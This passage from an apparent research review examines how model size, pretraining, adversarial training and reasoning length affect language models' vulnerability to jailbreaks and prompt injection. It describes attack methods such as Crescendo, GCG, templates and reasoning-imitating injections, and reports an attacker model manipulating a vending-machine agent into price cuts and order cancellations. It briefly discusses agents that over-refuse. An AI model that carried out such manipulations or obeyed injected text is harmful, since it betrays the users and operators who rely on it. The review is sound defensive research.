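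The correlation between model size and average attack success rate was only +0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the trend differed between attacks. Larger models tended to be easier to jailbreak with AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, two attacks written largely in meaningful language (correlations of +0.44 and +0.50, respectively). AutoDAN repeatedly mutates jailbreaks that people have written, and SimpleAdaptive combines an elaborate template with an optimised string.

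The pattern was different for the amount of pretraining data. Models trained on more tokens complied less often with direct harmful questions (−0.49) and with PEZ (−0.52), an attack that adds an optimised string. Compliance did not fall with more tokens under SimpleAdaptive (+0.15) or Crescendo (+0.14), which starts with a harmless conversation and steers it towards the harmful request over several turns.

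The contrast was even sharper for scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Higher-scoring models were much better at refusing direct questions (−0.71) but more vulnerable to Crescendo (+0.54) and SimpleAdaptive (+0.55). Wang and colleagues think more capable models are better at following the attacker's chain of reasoning. In support of this, the model families that best resisted complex attacks also gave the least relevant answers to them, which suggests they lost track of the request.

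The survey's results for four sizes of Qwen3, a family trained on the same data, show how much the trend with model size can vary between attacks. Each figure is a success rate in per cent.

| Attack | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no jailbreak | 36 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| PEZ (optimised string) | 43 | 29 | 21 | 20 |
| GCG (optimised string) | 51 | 74 | 70 | 67 |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 44 | 37 | 31 | 34 |
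| AutoDAN (mutated human jailbreaks) | 49 | 70 | 49 | 10 |
| Crescendo (gradual conversation) | 30 | 39 | 39 | 46 |
| SimpleAdaptive (template plus string) | 41 | 60 | 70 | 96 |

With 70 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss as chance. SimpleAdaptive's success rate more than doubled between the smallest and largest models. AutoDAN's rose and then fell sharply, as the two-factor illustration predicts when understanding improves first and compliance falls later. AutoDAN starts from well-known jailbreaks, so the largest model may have learned to recognise them in safety training, although the survey didn't test this.

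These success rates include questions that a model would have answered without any jailbreak, which can hide an attack's effect on weak models. StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat answered 76% of the harmful questions when asked directly and 66% under AutoDAN, a drop of 10 points. The 12-billion-parameter version answered 19% directly and 86% under AutoDAN, an increase of 67 points. The 20-point gap between the two AutoDAN rates doesn't show that the jailbreak had opposite effects on the two models.

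In *Turning Logic Against Itself*, Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025) found the same trend in much larger models. They tested smaller and larger members of the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and GPT families against one attack that exploits a model's reasoning. The larger models were more vulnerable, by an average of about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points on three sets of 50 harmful requests. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following. The GPT pair is weaker evidence than the others because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o belong to different generations.

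Their tests of defences suggest that the stronger models could recognise the attack when told to look for it, but often didn't by default. Across three sets of requests, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 58% to 86% of the time. When the prompt told the model to work out the intent behind a request before answering, the success rate fell to zero on all three sets. Someone who deploys a judge could add a similar instruction, though an attacker who knows about it might work around it.

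### Prompt injection across sizes

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test of prompt injection in *Readable Before Actionable*. They combined 40 injected commands with six templates and two kinds of harmless data to make 480 prompts, and gave the same set to five sizes of Qwen2.5 and to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Harmless tasks done correctly | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
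| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (quantized) | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 27.1% |

The attack success rate broadly rises with size up to 7 billion parameters. Part of the rise from the smallest model may reflect incompetence, since that model failed a quarter of its ordinary tasks and may have failed some of the attacker's too. Incompetence can't explain the difference between the 3-billion and 7-billion models, which both did every ordinary task correctly.

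The dip at 14 billion parameters is weak evidence that larger models recover. A gap of 4.5 points on 480 prompts could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues also quantized this model, storing each weight in four bits, to fit it on their hardware. In Wang and colleagues' survey, quantization slightly reduced jailbreak success rates on Qwen2.5 models, so it might have lowered this figure too.

Llama-3.1-8B is almost the same size as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the injections succeeded against it little more than half as often. Yu and colleagues conclude that parameter count alone doesn't explain vulnerability, and suggest that training methods and chat formatting may account for the difference.

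They also trained probes on the models' internal states to tell instructions from data. In all six models, a probe reached perfect accuracy within the first third of the layers. Even the smallest model therefore held information that could have helped it ignore the injected command. This probe test was less strict than others in the paper, and the probes may have picked up on formatting. Still, the result suggests that larger models have a signal separating instructions from data but fail to act on it.

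### Meaningless strings and meaningful prompts

Attacks that a model has to understand tend to work better on larger models, at least until developers train against them. The results for SimpleAdaptive, Crescendo and the reasoning-based attack all fit this pattern, which is the attack-surface argument in its simplest form. Longer context can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of Phi-3-mini that differ mainly in context length, and their three longest attacks had an average success rate of 37% against the long-context version and 23% against the other.

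Model size has a less consistent effect on attacks that use meaningless strings. A model doesn't need to understand these strings to be manipulated by them, so a small model's weaker comprehension doesn't protect it. Larger models often resist them better, as with PEZ and Howe and colleagues' film reviews, but there are clear exceptions, including spam and GCG on Qwen3.

Whether an attack is meaningful or meaningless only roughly predicts how its success changes with model size. PAP consists entirely of fluent persuasion, yet it worked slightly less well on the larger Qwen3 models. SimpleAdaptive, whose success rises most steeply with size, includes an optimised string. How much the model has to follow to be fooled may matter more than whether the text is readable. PAP makes a single persuasive request, while Crescendo requires the model to keep track of several turns.

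A small AI judge might therefore ignore an elaborate fake argument because it can't follow the reasoning, but still be fooled by a meaningless string. Its apparent robustness to the argument would also disappear if the attacker wrote a simpler argument.

### What the comparisons cannot separate

The correlations in Wang and colleagues' survey don't identify causes, because released models differ in several ways at once. For instance, the link between training tokens and resistance to direct questions could reflect newer safety training. Models from one family also share data and methods, so the 59 models provide much less than 59 independent pieces of evidence. Seven of them are successive versions of TinyLlama with the same 1.1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues call their analysis largely observational for reasons like these.

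Models of the same size can differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an average attack success rate of 29%. Two other models of that size, distilled from the same family of teachers but with examples of reasoning about safety, averaged 7% and 2%. The content of the distillation data probably explains much of this gap, which is larger than most of the differences between sizes in the survey.

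Comparisons within a family remove some of these problems, but they usually include only one pretrained model of each size. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a second pretraining run would change the results. They used one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three runs per recipe that differed only in random seed. Each of these 75 models went through the same safety training twice, again with different seeds, to produce 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from each model to every jailbreak prompt and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

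The correlation between how well the same prompts worked on two models was 0.984 when both were safety-trained copies of the same pretrained model. It fell to 0.811 when the models came from different pretraining runs on the same data, and to 0.779 when the data recipe also differed. More than four-fifths of the drop came from repeating the pretraining with a new seed. The best of 91 attack templates against one model was also the best against its counterpart from another pretraining run in only 27% of pairs.

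This makes single-attack trends across two or three sizes hard to trust. If a larger model is more vulnerable to one jailbreak, the reason could be its size or an accident of its pretraining run. Howe and colleagues repeated their classification experiments with at least three random seeds, but these can't show how much a new pretraining run would have changed the results. The problem is probably smaller for averages over many attacks, where such accidents should partly cancel out. The correlations describe which prompts work and don't measure how much a model's overall success rate varies between runs.

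### Changing pretraining directly

Another way to separate pretraining from size is to keep the size fixed and test a model at different points in its training. The Inverse Scaling Prize did this with 15 checkpoints of Anthropic models, from 33.6 million training tokens to 400 billion. The results varied widely between tasks. Performance on some tasks got worse as training went on, especially in larger models, and the trend on a single task could differ between small and large models. More pretraining is therefore no more reliable than more parameters at preventing this kind of failure.

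*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety measures entered the pretraining data, then attacked the models with GCG. With ordinary text generation, the timing had no noticeable effect on how easily the attack succeeded. With a generation method called SafeBeam, models were significantly more robust if the measures began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, after an initial period of training only on safe text.

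Earlier measures made safe and unsafe content easier to tell apart in the models' internal states. But this clearer distinction didn't by itself make the models harder to attack, as in Yu and colleagues' probe tests.

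## Experiments that vary adversarial training and attack compute

Training a model on attacks improves its robustness much more reliably than making it larger does. How much this helps depends on how hard the attacker tries and how closely new attacks resemble the ones used in training.

### Scaling laws for image classifiers

Much of the early work on adversarial training used image classifiers, where the attacker makes a tiny change to each pixel. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws to networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. They trained these on up to 100 million synthetic pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Schmidt and colleagues used. They attacked the pictures before each training step, so each step took about nine times as much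 compute as an ordinary one.

Larger networks, more data and better data all improved robustness. The best model classified 74% of attacked images correctly, three percentage points above the previous record, but the fitted curves level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, close to a billion times what the best model used.

In a small test, people also scored only about 90%, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fit. Tests of AI judges can have a similar problem. If an attack actually makes an answer better or worse, the judge should change its verdict, and a test that counts this as a failure understates the judge's robustness.

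### A training loop for language models

Howe and colleagues ran adversarial training on the Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers described earlier. Each round had four steps:

1. Attack a random subset of the training examples, tailoring each string to the current version of the model.
2. Add 200 attacked examples to a pool that carries over from round to round.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples with their correct labels, some from the pool and the rest from 20,000 clean examples.
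4. Save a copy of the model and start again.

The first round of training used 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones. Later rounds, starting with the fourth, used 800 attacked and 200 clean, with a preference for recent attacks and those the model handled worst. The clean examples keep the model from forgetting its original task. A fixed attack soon stops working on a model that trains against it, so Howe and colleagues also made the attack stronger as training went on. They used GCG, which builds a string using the model's gradients, and increased it from 8 iterations to 64.

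On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of every size, while accuracy on clean examples usually held steady or improved. Without adversarial training, a similar drop on the film reviews required about 1,500 times as many parameters.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more compute to become as robust as smaller ones. To keep total compute roughly equal, Howe and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model for 5 rounds and the 14-million-parameter one for 60. Larger models that started out more robust kept their lead during training but didn't extend it, so they may have needed fewer rounds partly because of that initial lead.

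### Attacks that differ from the training attacks

A developer can't train on every attack, so robustness has to carry over to new ones. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string one token at a time. Model size had little effect on how well this protection transferred.

Training on a weak attack protected small models against a stronger one more than it protected larger models. Training on random strings cut the success rate of GCG, the stronger attack, from above 95% to below 75% against small Pythia models, while larger models improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models learned a simple lesson about odd text at the end of a prompt, and that larger models had less to gain from it.

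Larger models did better when the attacker moved the adversarial string. All the training attacks put the string at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues inserted it 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. The smallest Qwen2.5 model stayed robust to the new position on spam but not on Harmless, the harder task of choosing the more harmless of two conversations.

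No model of any size tested reliably resisted the attack when the adversarial string came at the start of the text. Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed because it took a lot of compute. The result matters for judges because whoever writes a submission can usually put text anywhere in it. A judge trained only against attacks at the end of a text could still be vulnerable to one at the start.

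*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that score text, including rankers and reward models. Models trained to withstand word substitutions, or small changes to their internal representation of the text, remained vulnerable to attacks that insert content. An evaluator's resistance to one kind of attack is therefore limited evidence that it will resist another.

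### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues also compared how much each side has to spend. For Pythia models on the spam task, they plotted the compute an attacker needs per email to reach a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s corresponds to

A = k·Dˢ

Here A is attack compute, D is defence compute and k is a constant for each model. If the slope were 1, an attacker would have to double A to keep the same success rate when D doubled. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model size, so if both sides double their compute, the attacker succeeds more often.

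Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.5. Doubling defence compute then multiplies the compute an attacker needs by 2⁰·⁵, or about 1.41. The defender has to use four times as much compute to double what the attacker needs, and a hundred times as much to raise it tenfold.

The slope doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a talk on an earlier version of the experiments, one of the researchers said that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. But the defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs compute for every email. If training took 1,000 times as much compute as one attack, the attacker's total would overtake the defender's after 1,000 emails. At a 2% success rate, about 20 of those emails would get the wrong label.

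The lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so an attacker needs more compute to break a larger model at the same defence compute. If this shift continues as models grow, attack could eventually require more compute than defence, even though every line has a slope below 1. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers and a slope of 0.5.

| Defender's choice | Defence compute | Attack compute needed |
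|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 | 1 |
| Same model, ten times as much adversarial training | 10 | 3.2 |
| Model ten times larger, same number of rounds, attacker needs the same number of iterations | 10 | 10 |
| Model ten times larger, same number of rounds, attacker needs twice as many iterations | 10 | 20 |

In the third row, the larger model is no harder to fool per attempt. The attacker uses more compute only because each attempt means running a model ten times the size, and this alone makes the attacker's compute rise as fast as the defender's. In the last row, the larger model also resists more attempts, so the attacker's compute rises twice as fast as the defender's.

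The extrapolation therefore assumes that attackers have to run the large model themselves, though some could develop an attack on a small model and transfer it. It also leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, which is reasonable only if the developer wanted that model anyway, and it doesn't account for better attacks. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, such as a string placed 90% of the way through the text.

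Gleave argued in 2024 that larger models are harder to exploit but more valuable to exploit, so the balance might not change much. Attackers have more to gain from manipulating a judge that awards prize money or controls a training run, whatever its size, than from fooling a spam filter, so they have reason to put more effort into it.

### Cheap attacks

GCG requires a lot of compute, and larger models raise the compute needed for less demanding attacks much less. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute needed to jailbreak three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on half of 200 harmful requests. It compared GCG with PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request after each failure, and JailBroken, which picks from ready-made templates. The figures are in trillions of FLOPs per request.

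| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Increase from 0.5B to 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimised string) | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| PAIR (rewriting by a model) | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| JailBroken (templates) | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so most of the 20-fold rise in compute for GCG comes from running a larger model. The totals for all three attacks also include the compute used by a judge that checks whether each answer is harmful, and PAIR's includes the model that does the rewriting. This extra compute doesn't depend directly on the target's size, which partly explains why the attacks that use less compute show smaller increases. Templates still worked on 94% of requests against the largest model within ten tries, compared with 99% against the smallest. The offence-defence plot for GCG may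 therefore have little relevance to attackers who use templates.

Later stages of training don't always make a model harder to attack either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, after each stage of its post-training. Attack templates succeeded 50% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate example answers. The rate rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Training that improves a model's skills can apparently undo some of its earlier safety training.

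Safety training can make a model more resistant to one attack but less resistant to another. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% against Qwen3-4B to 75% against Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only one of these attacks would misjudge the training's effect.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used adversarial training on a far larger scale. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find prompt injections that work on its browser agent. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist them. In July 2026, it announced GPT-Red, a much stronger attacker that it keeps for internal use.

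*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker model of the same name through self-play, in which the attacker and defender models learn by competing. In each round, a defender gets an ordinary task, and GPT-Red gets a goal, such as leaking private data, and a place where an outsider could insert text, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing the format of a tool's output. Training rewards GPT-Red if a valid attack succeeds and the defender if it resists the attack and completes its task, then updates both models.

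GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call this training run the largest ever documented for safety. Howe and colleagues' attacks follow a fixed search procedure, but GPT-Red learns from experience and can change its whole approach when a defender improves.

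OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the GPT-Red attacker with human attackers on a copy of the scenarios from the public competition mentioned earlier. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. Part of this gap comes from GPT-Red's ability to test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers without that access and much better with it. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

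GPT-Red also manipulated a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of the agent. After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier on the company's hardest test of direct injections, which are messages that try to override higher-priority instructions. How much risk remains depends heavily on the test.

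| Test of GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, in environments held out of training | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, in the copied competition scenarios | below 4% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Strong indirect injections, datasets and domains held out of training | from 11% to just under 50% |

GPT-5.1 had failed 94.8% of the tests that used imitated reasoning, the kind of attack that Ye and colleagues studied. Adversarial training can therefore nearly eliminate a weakness that earlier defences had missed. But GPT-5.6 had trained on many attacks from GPT-Red, so this result doesn't show whether it learned a general rule or a long list of patterns.

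The last row is a better test of generalisation, though it may overstate the failure rate. Some of its attacks were included because they had worked especially well before, and labelling or scoring errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people for the competition, after a person corrected one grading mistake.

The 0.05% figure has a different limitation, which is that GPT-Red had finished its own training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. It could adjust its attacks during the test, but it had not been trained against GPT-5.6. A new version that had been would probably do better, and OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers. In its 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

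### Capability and adversarial training rose together

GPT-5.6 is also more capable than the models it replaced, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from capability. OpenAI had been training its production models against earlier versions of GPT-Red for about six months, and these attackers became stronger over time. Each new release therefore combined greater capability with harder adversarial training.

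A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues isolates the effect of the training. They trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model with a prompt, a fixed model that could test its attacks, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust against the third. Because the defender started with the same capability each time, the difference came from the attacker.

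To measure the effect of capability, OpenAI would have to train models of different capability against the same attacks. Howe and colleagues' experiment comes close, although each of their models faced attacks tailored to it. Their results suggest that capability and adversarial training reinforce each other. But their largest model had 12 billion parameters and did simple classification, so the results can't be used to estimate how much capability contributed to GPT-5.6's robustness.

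Refusals could also produce a misleading improvement, because an agent that stops work whenever it sees something odd would resist most injections but be of little use. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on general capabilities and on tasks designed to catch unnecessary refusals. It reports that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected and concludes that the gains came from better resistance to malicious instructions.

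A judge would need an equivalent check, because adversarial training could teach it to reject any submission that looks unusual. That would lower its false positive rate but penalise honest authors with an odd style. GPT-Red's goals included leaking data and breaking a developer's rules, so training on its attacks might not protect a judge from false claims such as invented citations.

### More attacks or more varied attacks

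A larger set of training attacks doesn't necessarily produce a more robust model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two tools that use reinforcement learning to find prompt injections, by running both against the agents' underlying models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

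He and colleagues then trained separate copies of each model on each collection. They used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested each copy on 40 new tasks with three attacks it hadn't seen. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
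|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the larger collection produced the agent that was easier to hijack. Only the first gap is large, at 19 tasks against 11, and it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The other gaps are one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates would probably be lower on a random sample.

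He et al. think the problem is repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished, it earns the most reward by using that trick again. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while using the same trick.

To test this explanation, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each attack redirected the agent, and condensed the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. They then scored how well the strategies collected so far explained a set of unseen attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2. PISmith's stopped rising early in training and sometimes fell. Both tools kept finding successful attacks, but those attacks added few new strategies.

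He and colleagues built a third tool, which earns extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy that isn't on its list. Its score against Qwen3-4B reached about 0.6, and training on its attacks gave the lowest attack success rate in all four settings, between 2.5% and 20%. It also had the largest collection, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so a large number of attacks isn't harmful in itself. But the tools differed in other ways, and He and colleagues don't claim that repetition is the only cause. Nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgement.

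Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran into the same problem. Their attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks when trained against a single defender, and training it against many defenders with different weaknesses produced more varied attacks. *PISmith* (2026) cites GPT-Red as evidence that an attacker can help train a defence if it keeps pace with that defence, which the fixed collections in He and colleagues' comparison couldn't do.

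Some of the low attack success rates in the table may come from agents that did less overall. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before supervised fine-tuning, but only 15% after fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks and 16% after fine-tuning on PISmith's. He and colleagues' full method, PIPETTE, combines the more varied attacks with training in which the agent checks whether each action serves the user's request. Llama-3.1-8B avoided the loss with this method, completing 41% of ordinary tasks.

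The full method also worked on larger models. The attack in these tests rewrites its injection up to 248 times, and the rates again come from the 40 chosen tasks.

| Model | Success rate before PIPETTE | Success rate after PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10% |

Before varied adversarial training, the two larger models were far easier to hijack than Llama. Llama's low rate may partly reflect incompetence, since it failed most of its ordinary tasks even without an attack. The models also come from different families, so the gap may have little to do with size. Training shrank the gap between the most and least vulnerable models from 30 tasks to 3, at least against attackers limited to about 250 tries.

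## Experiments that vary reasoning time

Scaling up a model or training it against attacks changes its weights. Longer reasoning can also make a model more capable, as with Qwen3's thinking budget, without changing its weights. If a model resists an attack better at high reasoning effort than at low effort, its size, training data and safety training can't explain the difference, since they are the same in both runs.

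Comparisons between models don't isolate the effect of reasoning time, because the models also differ in other ways. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 19 models working as agents. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks were easier to hijack, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within a single model, however, run length was almost unrelated to whether the attack succeeded, so the correlation between models probably reflects some other difference between them.

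### OpenAI's experiments with o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They did not train the models against the attacks or warn them what form an attack would take.

In the simplest tests, the prompt contained a maths problem and a block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker wrote this block to try to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour, as in many-shot jailbreaking. In another, a language model rewrote the block after each failure, up to 25 times. A third fed optimised numbers directly into the model, which is possible only with access to its weights.

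The attacks' success rate generally fell as the model reasoned for longer, often to near zero. More examples made the many-shot attack stronger, but it still failed at every attack length tested when the model reasoned for long enough. The pattern was similar when the model answered questions using a web page with planted instructions.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three middle levels were similar to one another. Each average covers only 20 successful attacks. When Zaremba and colleagues reused these attacks at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

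More reasoning did not always make the model harder to manipulate. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack's success rate first rose with reasoning, because a model that reasoned very little couldn't follow the attacker's pattern, and then fell. The two-factor illustration shows the same rise and fall, but here it occurred within a single model.

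On requests for harmful information, the attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It could remove the obvious bad intent from a request, so that answering no longer clearly broke the policy. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the policy's ambiguity. Reasoning helps a model apply a rule but can't settle what a vague rule means. A judge that has to decide whether an essay is "insightful" might therefore gain less from extra reasoning than one that checks a numerical answer.

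At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than on typical ones. A confusing prompt could both lengthen the reasoning and make the model fail, so this doesn't contradict the main result. But Zaremba and colleagues suspect that attackers could deliberately get a model stuck in unproductive reasoning. They also found an attack that makes a model think less, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A defender could detect this attack by flagging unusually short reasoning.

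### Reasoning and adversarial training

Altered images were harder to defend against. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of a set of attacked pictures, and still misclassified 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that reasoning can't protect a model from an attack if the model can't make sense of the attacked input. On this view, reasoning helps most in models that have already trained on similar material.

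The test used 200 pictures and three related models that had received different amounts of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Adversarial training | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

Without adversarial training, reasoning helped about half as much on attacked pictures as on unaltered ones, but with it the gains were about equal. This is modest evidence, because the gains on attacked pictures differ by only nine pictures between the top and bottom rows. A 90-billion-parameter model without adversarial training gained only half a point on attacked pictures, so size didn't make up for the missing training. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained significantly from thousands of tokens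 of reasoning only after McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images.

### Replication on open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, 2025) repeated the text experiments on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of reasoning with budget forcing. If a model reaches its token limit, the software ends the reasoning and asks for a final answer. If the model stops early, the software adds "Wait" to make it continue.

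As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, most models got better at ignoring instructions planted in data. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of them at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. It also got better at protecting a secret contained in its prompt, succeeding in about 60% of attempts at the smallest budget and 80% at the largest. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, as in OpenAI's experiments.

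Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on planted instructions to their prompts, which told the models not to follow any instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the models more chances to apply that rule. But the planted instructions were harmless questions, such as what a book is made of, and did not adapt to the model. Cutting a model off after 100 tokens may also make it worse than a model that normally answers at once, which would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

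### Visible and hidden reasoning

The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for failures in the reasoning rather than in the final answer. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of planted instructions that left no trace in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning budget grew.

Their explanation is that a longer chain has more places to go wrong. If each token has a chance p of containing something the attacker wants, the chance that this happens at least once in L tokens is

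1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, this comes to 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000.

The formula counts every slip, including those the model later corrects, but the final answer also depends on how often the model recovers. Suppose an attack misleads a model half the time before the model starts to reason. At each step, a model on the right track has a 2% chance of going wrong, and a misled one has a 10% chance of correcting itself.

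| Reasoning steps | Misled at some point | Misled at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 59% | 26% |
| 50 | 82% | 17% |

Longer reasoning therefore makes a slip more likely but a wrong answer less likely, as in Wu and colleagues' results. The value in the last column levels off at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 17%, after which more reasoning doesn't help. If the two rates were swapped, the value would climb towards 83%, and the model would do better to answer immediately. Real steps aren't independent, because a model that accepts a false premise early may build on it and become less likely to notice the error.

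Which column matters depends on what the attacker wants. An author who wants a higher mark gains nothing from an error in the judge's reasoning if the verdict is still correct. Wu and colleagues make the same point about prompt injection in general. Visible reasoning is a greater risk when it reveals a secret, which for a judge might be the reference answer. It could also show an attacker why an attempt failed.

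Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk if the model can use tools while it thinks, because correcting a mistake later doesn't undo a tool call. In a simulation of such tools, Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack when it reasoned for 100 tokens, but about 87% of attacks when it reasoned for 8,000. Hidden reasoning can also leak. Participants in a public contest exposed the reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

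Attackers can also influence reasoning without seeing it. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that injections written in the style of an agent's own reasoning succeeded up to 50% of the time, while similar standard injections never succeeded. Fortune (2025) describes a jailbreak that floods a model's reasoning with harmless content. Its success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% at natural lengths and at least 80% with extended reasoning. The attacker supplied much of the content of that reasoning, so the extra reasoning didn't necessarily go into checking the request. This may explain why the trend appears to be the opposite of OpenAI's result.

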